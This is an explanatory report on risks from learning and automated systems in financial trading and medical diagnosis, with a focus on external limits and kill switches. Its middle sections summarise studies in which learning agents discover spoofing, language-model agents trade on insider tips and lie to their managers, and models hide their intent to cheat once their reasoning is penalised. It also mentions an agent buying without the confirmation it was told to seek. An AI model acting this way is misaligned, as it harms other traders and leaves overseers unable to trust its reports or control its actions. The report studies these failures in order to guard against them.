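The firm could instead add its own penalty to the reward and apply it as soon as the system manipulates the market. Someone would then have to define manipulation precisely enough for a computer to check. As Byrd (2022) points out in *Learning Not to Spoof*, US law defines spoofing by the trader's intention to cancel an order before it trades. A computer can record that a trader cancelled an order, but not whether the trader intended to cancel it when placing it.

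### Spoofing that nobody programmed

In FMSB's scenario of learning agents in the corporate bond market, an agent rewarded for good execution might learn that placing large orders on the opposite side of the market and quickly cancelling them improves its chance of completing its target trade. FMSB calls such unintended spoofing "conceptually possible" and wants separate controls that look for prohibited patterns, because independent order limits can cap the size of an order but don't detect the purpose of a series of orders.

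Byrd had already shown this in a simulated market with about a thousand traders, ten of which predicted short-term price moves from the waiting orders. Byrd added a Q-learning agent whose reward was its trading profit minus a small cost for each request to the exchange. It could buy at once, offer to buy slightly below the current price, sell, cancel its orders or do nothing. Each action was legitimate by itself, and none was labelled "spoofing". The agent trained for ten simulated days, and Byrd then measured its results over ten more, repeating the experiment with different random conditions.

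For comparison, Byrd also ran a trader that followed fixed, honest rules and a learner that could not place the lower offers or cancel orders. A separate neural network, trained on examples from a spoofing program that Byrd had written, scored each trader's actions from 0 (no sign of spoofing) to 1.

| Trader | Mean daily profit ($) | Spoofing score | Mean daily loss of the order-watching traders ($) |
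|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rules | 517 | 0.000 | 1,654 |
| Learner unable to spoof | 405 | 0.000 | 1,776 |
| Unrestricted learner | 61,764 | 0.755 | 756,587 |
| Learner with reduced reward for spoofing | 19,987 | 0.072 | 86,130 |
| Learner steered away from spoofing actions | 21,871 | 0.043 | 83,964 |

The unrestricted learner made about 150 times as much as the one that could not spoof, mostly at the expense of the traders who watched the waiting orders. It also suffered rare but very large losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when other traders accepted its spoof orders.

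The last two rows show Byrd's attempts to fix the problem, both of which sharply lowered the spoofing score. In the first, the reward for a profitable sale was the profit multiplied by (1 − spoofing score), so a profit of 100 with a score of 0.8 earned a reward of 20. In the second, the software lowered the probability of any action that would make the recent sequence look more like spoofing.

Byrd concludes that the guided learners stayed profitable without learning to spoof. The table leaves some doubt, because these learners still made about fifty times as much as the one that could not spoof, and the order-watching traders still lost nearly fifty times as much. This might be because the guided learners had more legitimate actions to choose from, or because the scoring network rated some harmful behaviour as harmless. Byrd acknowledges that the guidance can discourage only what the network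 recognises. Removing the ability to cancel orders would be safer, but a market maker cannot work without it.

Byrd had programmed how the other traders would react, so the result might have depended on those choices. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas used real market data instead. They modelled a market maker that earns the gap between its buying and selling prices and is penalised for holding too many shares. They then worked out the conditions under which any algorithm that finds the best strategy for this market maker would spoof, even though spoofing is not on its list of actions.

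Spoofing is profitable only if other traders respond to the balance of waiting orders, and on Nasdaq they do. In April 2023, immediate orders to buy Apple shares arrived 0.525 times a second when most waiting orders were to buy, but only 0.060 times a second when most were to sell. One setting in a trading algorithm is how strongly the firm objects to holding shares. For every stock that Cartea and colleagues examined, an algorithm would learn to spoof at some range of this setting, and greater tolerance for holding shares led to more spoofing. A manager could change the setting for ordinary business reasons without realising that it also affects whether the algorithm manipulates the market. Two such algorithms could also learn to coordinate their spoofing.

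Learners can arrive at other kinds of manipulation. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained an agent in a simulated market where its own trades moved the price. It had to begin and end each session with no shares. After 500 practice sessions, it bought in each of the first 20 steps and sold everything in the last. With moderate price swings, the agent made money on average and did better than a conventional program that had the right equations for the market but had to estimate their parameters from data. With large price swings, no method made a reliable profit.

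The designers' choice of reward pushed the agent in this study towards manipulation, although it had no description of the strategy. The reward formula favoured buying at each step, and the rules forced the agent to sell at the end. When the researchers reversed the sign in the formula, the agent learned to sell first instead.

*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) reviews several simulations of spoofing and concludes that spoofing "arises often". This is fair for simulated markets where spoofing is possible, but none of these studies documents a learned spoofing strategy in live trading. The Nasdaq data show only that the incentive exists. Byrd reads American regulatory guidance as saying that reckless trading is not a violation, so accidental spoofing by a learning system might not be one either, even though it would cost other traders as much money as deliberate spoofing.

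### A language model with a tip

A language-model agent can adopt an unwanted strategy without any trial and error in a market. *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, acted as an investment manager at a fictional firm that needed better results. GPT-4 received a tip about a merger that was not yet public. It often bought shares on the tip and then usually gave its manager a false reason for the trade, although nobody had told it to lie.

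GPT-4 is long out of date, but the scenario has become a standard test for newer models. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran it on seven models with downloadable weights from the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma 3 families, mostly released in 2024 and early 2025. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others three agents divided it. The first gathered information, the second recommended a strategy, and the third made the trade and wrote the report. No prompt told the agents to use the tip or conceal it. The researchers varied the kind of pressure on the agents and their instructions, which ranged from ethical to ruthless, and ran each combination 100 times.

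Single agents traded illegally on the tip in 35.4% of runs, and splitting the work among a team raised that to 68.2%. In both cases, about nine in ten of those trades came with a report that hid or misrepresented the role of the tip. When the manager asked directly, the agents almost always kept to the false account.

Ethical instructions generally helped, but under the most threatening condition, which the researchers call "existential pressure", teams given those instructions still traded on the tip and maintained a false account in 80% of runs. A firm that relies on a line in the prompt about obeying the law would have little protection under that kind of pressure.

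Training worked better. Onyame and colleagues first trained the models on general examples of honest answers, none about insider trading. This cut the share of runs in which a team traded on the tip from 68% to 37%. In a second stage, each model wrote its own answers while a smaller, honesty-trained model assigned probabilities to every possible next word. Training then moved the first model's probabilities towards the smaller model's. After both stages, the share of runs in which a team kept up a false story fell from 62% to 15%, and for single agents from 31% to 6%. The improvement is large, but a 6% rate would be alarming in a bank. An automated judge classified the answers, so some may be in the wrong category.

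In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tests two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and argues against reading too much into the scenario. The prompt supplies the role, the goal and the pressure, so a model can give a false report without having any deceptive aim of its own. A false report can also be partly due to chance, because these systems sample each word from a set of probabilities and can produce a false answer even when they assign the true one a higher probability.

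To separate these causes, Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured "yes" or "no" before it answered a question about whether it had received inside information. When the manager did not already know about the tip, the preference for concealment was higher by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. So the models' answers depended on whether there was anyone to mislead. But the effect varied greatly with the wording of the question, from 8 to 59 points in Gemma and from 1 to 25 in Qwen.

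Whose aim the deception served matters little to a compliance officer, because the trade and the report are just as wrong either way. The cause matters more for the remedy, because if a particular role or threat in the prompt brings out the behaviour, the firm can remove it and test again. Neither study covers the OpenAI and Anthropic models behind Robinhood's ready-made agents, so the rates they found are weak evidence of how often those models would do the same.

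### Shortcuts in medical images

Most diagnostic software learns from labelled images instead of rewards, but its training target also differs from what its developers want. They want it to find disease, while training only makes its answers match the labels. Any feature that tends to accompany the disease in the training images can help it match them, even if the feature has nothing to do with the patient's body. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut.

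Zech and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2018 in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a model on images from Mount Sinai in New York, where 34.2% of the images came from patients with pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. They scored the model by how often it ranked an image with pneumonia above one without it, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

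The model scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospital systems, but only 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. Ranking the images from the first two systems only by where they came from scored 0.861. X-rays contain many clues to their origin, such as the metal markers that technicians use to show left and right, and a neural network could identify the hospital system almost perfectly. Much of the model's score of 0.931 could therefore have come from recognising the hospital.

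Treatment can create a shortcut as well. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on the X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, 2020) examined a model for detecting collapsed lungs. On the same kind of scale, the model scored 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, a weakness hidden by its overall score of 0.87. The patients without a drain have the most to gain from an alert, because their condition may still be undiagnosed.

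The problem persists in larger models. *Current Pathology Foundation Models Are Unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) reports tests of ten foundation models for pathology, which are general models that developers adapt to tasks such as finding cancer in tissue samples. All ten strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from. Biological features outweighed the differences between centres in only one model, and then only slightly. A diagnostic tool built on such a model could learn to rely on this information, though it will not necessarily do so.

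Shortcuts are hard to notice because models are usually tested on images from the same hospitals as their training images, so a model that relies on a shortcut still passes. Testing at a new hospital can expose the problem. Scoring patients without a drain separately can too, but someone must first suspect that the model relies on the drain.

### Whether explanations help

An obvious response is to ask the system why it acted as it did, and firms are often legally expected to have an answer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) notes that regulation assumes a firm will be able to explain any failure of control. The AFM likewise wants trading behaviour to remain traceable and auditable afterwards.

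Some explanations are calculated from the model itself. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) describes simulated traders with different rewards. It uses SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs, to check that each trader relies on the signals one would expect given its reward. A similar method for images produces a heatmap of the areas that most affected the result. If the brightest spot is a metal marker in the corner of the image, the developers have found that the model is using a shortcut.

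An ordinary-looking explanation is weak evidence that a system has learned the intended strategy. An honest market maker and a spoofer may both rely on the balance of waiting orders, so a list of important inputs would not distinguish them. A heatmap centred on the lung does not show whether a diagnostic system is detecting disease or a chest drain, because the drain lies in the same place.

Language models can explain themselves fluently, but this makes their explanations easier to read, not more reliable. Reed and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasoning has "no necessary connection with the truth". An experiment by Shkolnikov shows how this can happen. Two models were given a list of ten options and told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later which they had chosen, they named different options in different runs, although every run had been identical up to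 that point, so no choice could have existed before the question. When the text they had received did contain a secret choice, they reported it almost every time. After sampling had produced a choice, the models also gave reasons that fitted it, whether or not those reasons had played any part.

The reasoning that a model writes before it acts is more useful to an overseer because it can influence the action, but training can make it unreliable as evidence. Google reported such a case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways of gaming a task, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model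 had improved much more than it had. Google cites this case to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found a similar effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they deliberately penalised a model for writing about cheating on programming tasks, it learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating.

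A trading firm could make the same mistake by marking down an agent whenever its log contains a suspicious sentence. The agent would then be rewarded for a clean log even if its trades were improper. Rewarding agents for what they report to a manager can cause the same problem. *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026) studies this in a simulated trading firm. In one version, a manager who cannot see the trades divides money between two language-model traders according to what they report, so a false report can win a trader more money. In the other, the money is divided according to what they actually did, so a false report gains them nothing.

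This supports FMSB's preference for monitoring outputs, because a firm can check whether an output is reproducible and how well it turned out even when nobody can explain it. *ReguSim* (2026), which tests language models as traders and as market monitors, takes the same approach. Its model traders supply their reasoning and a statement on compliance, but the assessment uses only their actions and the resulting accounts. In one monitoring test example, a trader cancels seven large orders while completing two small ones. All four AI monitors, including Claude Fable and Kimi K3, identified this as spoofing from the order record alone. In another example, two of the four attributed suspicious trades to the wrong trader, so a person would still need to check an alert before acting on it.

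Orders reveal spoofing because the offence is a pattern of orders. They help much less with insider trading, since a purchase based on a tip can look exactly like one based on research. Diagnostic outputs have the same weakness, because a model that recognises the chest drain gives the right answer for every patient who has one. In these cases the overseer does need to know why the system acted, but can find out by experiment instead of asking it. A firm can rerun the trading agent with the tip removed and see whether it still buys. A developer can cover the marker or digitally remove the drain and see whether the diagnosis changes. These tests need a copy of the system as it was when it acted, including any memory, and several runs if its answers vary by chance.

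## Acting faster than people can respond: order limits and kill switches

Experiments like these take hours or days, while a trading system can do ruinous damage in minutes. In the best-documented case, on 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because a fixed program kept sending orders that nobody wanted. The program did not adapt or pursue a reward, so the case shows that a fast system can cause huge losses without learning.

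### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to SMARS, a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

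In late July 2012 Knight installed new code in SMARS so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The engineers intended the new code to replace Power Peg, and they reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers that ran SMARS. Knight had no written procedure requiring anyone to check the work, and nobody did.

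On 1 August the setting started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. The eighth server kept sending small orders regardless of how many had already filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion more stock than it owned in 74 others. In 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

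Staff could have caught the fault before the market opened. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building in an account for trades that the firm's systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The monitoring tool did not display the limit or generate an alert, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

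The engineers then had to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. As a result, the setting started Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses grew faster.

### What each second cost

Knight's loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $170,000 a second. The actual rate was uneven, because the loss depended on how prices moved and on what Knight later paid to get out of its positions. At the average rate, the firm would have lost about $10 million even if a person had noticed the problem, understood it and stopped the router within one minute. An automatic check that acted within a hundredth of a second would have limited the loss to about $1,700.

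A limit on the firm's position changes the calculation:

loss without a limit ≈ value traded per second × seconds × adverse price move

largest loss with a limit = position limit × adverse price move

The second line does not include time. Knight's unwanted positions, bought and sold, added up to $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million for every second of the incident. If software had enforced the $2 million limit, it would have blocked further orders in less than a second. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, which on $2 million would have been $140,000. A person could then have taken an hour to respond without the position growing. The price might move further in that hour, but shares that a firm has bought cannot lose more than their full value. Shares that it has sold without owning them are riskier, because the price of buying them back has no upper limit.

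A position limit has to count waiting orders as well as completed trades. Suppose the limit is 10,000 shares and a program holds 9,000, with five orders of 1,000 waiting. Each order passes a check against current holdings alone, but if all five fill, the program will hold 14,000. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but those limits did not include waiting orders.

A position limit also doesn't catch losses from rapid buying and selling. A program that buys 1,000 shares at $10.01 and immediately sells them at $10.00 loses $10 each time and holds almost nothing. If it does this ten times a second for 45 minutes, it loses $270,000. Firms therefore add a limit on losses, a limit on repeated trading, or both. Knight had a loss limit that automatically shut down certain strategies in one of its trading groups, but it had nothing similar for SMARS.

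### The checks an order meets

An order from a well-run firm passes several automatic checks before it reaches an exchange, and people monitor what happens afterwards. Each control catches a different kind of mistake, and two of the most common controls would not have stopped Knight's router.

| Control | What it does | Effect on a fault like Knight's |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Rejects an order priced too far from the market | None: Knight had a collar of 9.5%, but it did not cover these orders |
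| Maximum order size | Rejects an order for too many shares or too much money | None: the average trade was only about 100 shares |
| Limit on messages or repeated trades | Stops a program that sends too many orders or repeats itself too often | Stops it early |
| Position limit | Rejects orders that would make the firm's holdings too large | Stops it in about a second, if set at $2 million |
| Loss limit | Stops trading after a set loss | Stops it, but only once prices have moved against the firm |
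| Real-time alert | Tells staff that something unusual is happening | Helps as fast as someone reacts |
| Kill switch | Cancels open orders and stops new ones | Works once someone decides to use it |

SEC Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, already required some of these controls when Knight's router failed. The rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. A broker must have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that exceed sensible price or size limits or look like duplicates. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule contains no numerical limits and no reference to a kill switch.

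Knight had reviewed its controls against this rule and concluded that it complied. In the review, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) had brought under the rule.

The European rules are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, also remains part of UK law. It requires price collars, maximum order values, maximum order volumes and message limits for every financial instrument. Firms must count each order toward these limits as soon as they send it. After a preset number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch off automatically until a designated employee turns it back on. Firms also set market and credit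 risk limits, and must block orders that would breach their own risk thresholds.

While an algorithm is trading, both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor it in real time. Their system must alert them within five seconds of the event. At Knight's average rate of loss, a firm would lose about $850,000 in those five seconds, before anyone had read the alert. The alert deadline is useful mainly because automatic limits have already capped the damage that can occur in the meantime.

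Not all firms apply these rules well. In 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) examined pre-trade controls with the EU's national market regulators, whose work it coordinates. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built such controls into their trading, but that practices differed and were "not always robust". The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that most firms trading with their own money understood RTS 6 but that their compliance varied significantly, according to *FCA*, a note by the law firm CMS.

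### Why the limits belong outside the model

Power Peg's counter acted as a limit, but it was part of the program it was supposed to stop, and a change to that program disabled it. Knight's other checks acted before orders reached SMARS, so none of them covered the orders that the faulty router sent to the exchanges. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those that entered it, which would have caught the fault even if nobody knew Power Peg existed.

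A firm has more reasons to keep the limits separate from the trading system if that system learns. If the designers put a position limit into the reward as a penalty, the system may exceed the limit whenever the expected profit outweighs the penalty. Retraining can also weaken any caution the model has learned. Neither problem affects a separate check. It only compares two numbers and rejects the order if one is too large, so an engineer can test it completely.

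Instructions to a language-model agent are weaker still. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post by Denton on the Bank of England's staff blog, mentions a journalist whose OpenAI agent was supposed to ask for confirmation before buying anything but spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking, and no external control blocked the payment.

ESMA differs somewhat in recommending that firms write hard limits into the algorithm's own code where possible, so that the algorithm cannot produce an order that breaks them. This is compatible with a separate check as long as the limit is in fixed code that the learning part cannot alter. But the limit can fail along with the rest of the program, as Knight's counter did, so a firm that follows this advice should have a second check where orders leave.

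Who can change the limits matters as much as where the code runs. The American rule requires financial limits to stay under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer's bot cannot raise its own limit. ESMA expects firms that give clients direct access to a market to apply their own controls, whatever checks the client has. FMSB argues that keeping controls independent of the trading system becomes more important as AI systems become more autonomous. It warns that using AI in the controls themselves would weaken this protection, though it has not seen firms do so in wholesale markets.

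### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for the value. At more than $7,600 a unit, the basket came to $444 billion. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader missed the mistake because a price feed was down and the software had used a price of −1 instead. When the trader checked the field that normally shows the total value, it showed −58,000,000, as expected for a $58 million sale.

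The order system then displayed 711 warnings in a single pop-up window, which showed 18 lines at a time. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, lists 65 of them as hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The other 646 were soft blocks, which a trader can override, and the trader dismissed them all with one click, without scrolling down. A second window showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

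| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on entry to the trading algorithm | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by other controls during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest of the order, about 14 minutes after entering it. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and the mistake cost the bank $48 million. It could have cost far more if the trader had chosen to sell at once, but the algorithm was set to spread its sales over the day, so most of the basket was still unsold.

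The people meant to be on the loop did not stop the order. Eight minutes before it was placed, the usual monitoring team had handed over to another desk because of staff leave. The covering desk received 284 alerts about very large orders and did not escalate them. It was busy calling other trading desks and reading news reports to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later. The trader discovered the mistake without their help at 9:07, when a risk screen showed a large and rapidly growing position in the wrong direction. Cancelling took several attempts and another three minutes.

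The hard blocks worked as configured, but Citigroup had configured them badly. They allowed each order to be worth up to $2 billion, so a basket of 349 orders worth almost $700 billion could have passed that check. Citigroup needed a limit on the basket as a whole. Its New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, and the FCA concluded that the same block in London would have stopped every order. The bank added that block in London within two weeks and cut the single-order limit to $250 million. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million.

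Even a good hard limit lets some large mistakes through, because it must allow the largest trade that the desk might legitimately make. A $4 billion limit, for example, would not stop a trader who typed one extra zero and sold $580 million instead of $58 million. Soft warnings are meant to catch mistakes of that size. Citigroup's soft limits were strict enough, at $50 million for one order and $100 million for a basket. But the basket warning was only a notice that the software could not calculate the total, and it appeared among hundreds of other warnings.

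Making warnings harder to dismiss would help. ESMA recommends that traders should have to do something active to override a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details. It also wants repeated warnings to alert the monitoring staff. Under RTS 6, a firm can release an order stopped by a hard block only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade, after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. ESMA adds that traders must not get round the block by splitting the order.

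Soft blocks do little to restrain an AI agent. If a broker's software returns a warning as text, the agent can confirm the order in its next step, and it may do so every time. A warning can restrain an agent only if a person or a separate program has to clear it.

Limits can also become outdated. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, the bank raised the threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it again until after the incident. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have suspended more and reduced the sales.

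### A tip of $250,000

One AI agent lost everything it held because it had only an instruction, not a hard limit, to prevent mistakes. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that on 22 February 2026 a cryptocurrency trading bot called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger on X its entire holdings, worth about $250,000 by its own account, instead of a small tip. An OpenAI employee had built the bot days earlier, instructed it to "make no mistakes" and funded it with $50,000.

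A maximum value for each transfer would have stopped this, if software outside the agent had enforced it. With a cap of $100, the wallet would have rejected the transfer whether the agent had misread the request, confused two units or used the wrong tool. Most other controls would have failed. A limit on repeated trades does not catch a single transfer, and a position limit restricts only what an agent accumulates. An alert or a kill switch would have been too late. Human approval could have worked, but only if the person had read the amount.

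The owner could also have limited the loss by keeping most of the money in a wallet the agent could not use. Robinhood's separate accounts for agents apply the same idea to shares. Denton suggests that regulators could cap the value or number of payments from wallets that agents control, and require the wallets to be registered and unusual payments to get extra checks. Banks and card networks could enforce such rules because payments pass through them. An agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet can bypass both, at least until someone converts the tokens into ordinary money, so the person who builds the agent has to build the cap as well.

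### What a kill switch leaves behind

Under RTS 6, a firm must have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue. It must also know which algorithm, trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. A kill switch does not reverse completed trades, so if Knight had used one after one minute, it would still have held roughly $150 million of unwanted positions.

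Stopping orders can create a new risk when two trades are supposed to offset each other. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes an earlier incident at Citigroup, in May 2018, when a client wanted to move its holding of about 3.5 million shares from another bank. Citigroup had to buy and sell the same number of shares at the day's closing price. The exchange correctly rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff split the purchase into smaller orders and got 2 million shares through, but they did not see the alert about the rejected sale until the closing auction was over. The purchase pushed the price up, and when it fell back the next morning, Citigroup lost $2.7 million. A kill switch can do similar harm if it cancels a sale meant to balance a purchase.

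Other people may also depend on the system. A market maker's open orders are prices at which others can trade, and a broker's router carries its customers' orders. SMARS handled at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting it would have interrupted a service. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading. They must also have a policy for using the kill switch and a plan for managing the remaining orders and positions, and test these arrangements every year.

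A firm cannot always stop trading both immediately and in an orderly way. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a firm to have separate switches for separate systems, rather than one button that cancels everything, and to use gradual procedures to avoid disrupting the market. But a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders, or any subset of them, immediately. The ability to cancel a subset makes the requirement workable, because a firm that can identify the faulty algorithm can stop it and leave the others running. Knight's staff could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from, so they had to choose between disconnecting a whole router and letting the losses continue while they investigated.

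Disconnecting Knight's system would have been much cheaper, but the choice is harder at the time, because a false alarm has an immediate cost and the person who stopped the system may get the blame. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Written triggers for disconnecting help, and automatic ones help more. Under the RTS 6 rule on repeated executions, the system stops by itself and a person has to restart it. If that person responds slowly, the firm loses some business, but its trading losses don't grow. However, automatic triggers may go off in a turbulent market, when other traders most need the firm's prices.

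Another objection is that an AI agent may have no single off switch. Denton points out that agents can run across several cloud services and countries, and thinks some might resist being shut down. The best reply is that the firm does not need to stop the agent from running, because a broker can withdraw the agent's access to the account, which keeps its orders from reaching the market. Denton makes a similar argument about payments, and adds that such a measure is easy to reverse if it proves unnecessary. But this approach only works if the agent needs a broker or bank.

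A firm's kill switch covers only its own orders. The Bank of England is considering guardrails that would limit or stop trading across the whole market, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

### Switching off a diagnostic tool

Diagnosis rarely requires a response within seconds. Software that warns of sepsis or a stroke has to work much faster than an eye-screening device, but the greatest danger is usually a late or missed warning, which a faster way to stop the software would not prevent.

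Deciding whether to switch off a faulty tool is harder in medicine, because patients may have no other way to get the service. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people a month, of whom 50 have the disease. The software normally finds 45 of them, but after a bad update it finds only 35. If the clinic switches the software off and has no replacement, it finds none. If specialists read 400 of the images instead, they will find about 20, even if they make no mistakes. The clinic would do better to leave the faulty software on for the moment and have the specialists read 400 of the images it clears.

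This comparison leaves out false reassurance. A patient whom the software wrongly clears may ignore later symptoms, while a patient who has not been checked knows that they still need to be. The balance also changes if the clinic can return to the previous version of the software the same day. If it cannot, it can still photograph patients while the tool is off and have specialists read the images later. For most people with diabetic eye disease, a result that comes a few weeks late is much better than a wrong one. A suspected stroke cannot wait, so a hospital needs a doctor ready to read the scans before it switches the software off.

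## What happens when many systems react to one another

A trading firm or a hospital can usually test only its own system. Systems that each pass their tests can still do damage together, either by making the same mistake at the same moment or by reacting to one another.

Suppose 20 firms each use a model to estimate what a share is worth. Each estimate contains a random error with standard deviation s, and the errors of any two firms have a correlation of r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. The sum of n such errors has a variance of ns² + n(n − 1)rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

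s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

With 20 firms and s = 1, the variance is 0.05 if the errors are independent and 0.525 if r is 0.5. Independent errors mostly cancel out, and firms that think the share is cheap trade with firms that think it is expensive. Firms with correlated errors tend to be wrong in the same direction and want to buy or sell together. At r = 0.5, the 20 firms provide about as much diversity as two independent ones, and adding more would hardly help because the variance never falls below 0.5.

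A regulator that tests each model separately can measure the size of its errors, but can't tell whether they are correlated with other models' errors. To find that out, it has to compare the models with one another. Firms are likely to have correlated errors if they buy the same data, train on the same history or build on the same supplier's language model.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Besides making correlated errors, systems can trigger harmful reactions in one another. The best-documented case is the flash crash of 2010, for which the US futures regulator (the CFTC) and the SEC had the trading records. Their findings, published in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, begin with a single large sale at a time when traders were already nervous about European debt.

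At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company's algorithm was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale would finish.

The rule assumed that high volume meant the market could absorb more selling, but *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) points out that the algorithm's own sales raised the volume, which made it sell faster. In a simplified example, suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute and the algorithm begins by selling 900. If fast traders then make each of those 900 contracts change hands five times, the next minute's volume is 14,500 and the algorithm sells 1,305. Its sales level off at about 1,640 a minute. If each contract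 changes hands ten times, they level off at 9,000. Above about eleven times, they keep growing until the order is complete.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, passed the contracts around, buying from the fund at first and then selling. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the price of the futures fell by about 3%, according to FOW's summary of the official report, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. In one 14-second span after 2:45, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

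Many automated systems in the stock market then paused because prices had moved too far. Pausing was a sensible precaution for each firm, much like using a kill switch. But together the pauses removed most of the buyers, and some shares briefly traded for a cent.

The evidence that algorithms drove this crash is strong. The same fund had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, but with settings that took price and time into account, according to The TRADE's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*. That sale took more than five hours, while the one in May took about 20 minutes. But the algorithm did what people had told it to do, high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the three previous days, and nothing in the official account depends on a system that learned. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".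 Prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, who had been spoofing the same contract that day.

### The false tariff post of April 2025

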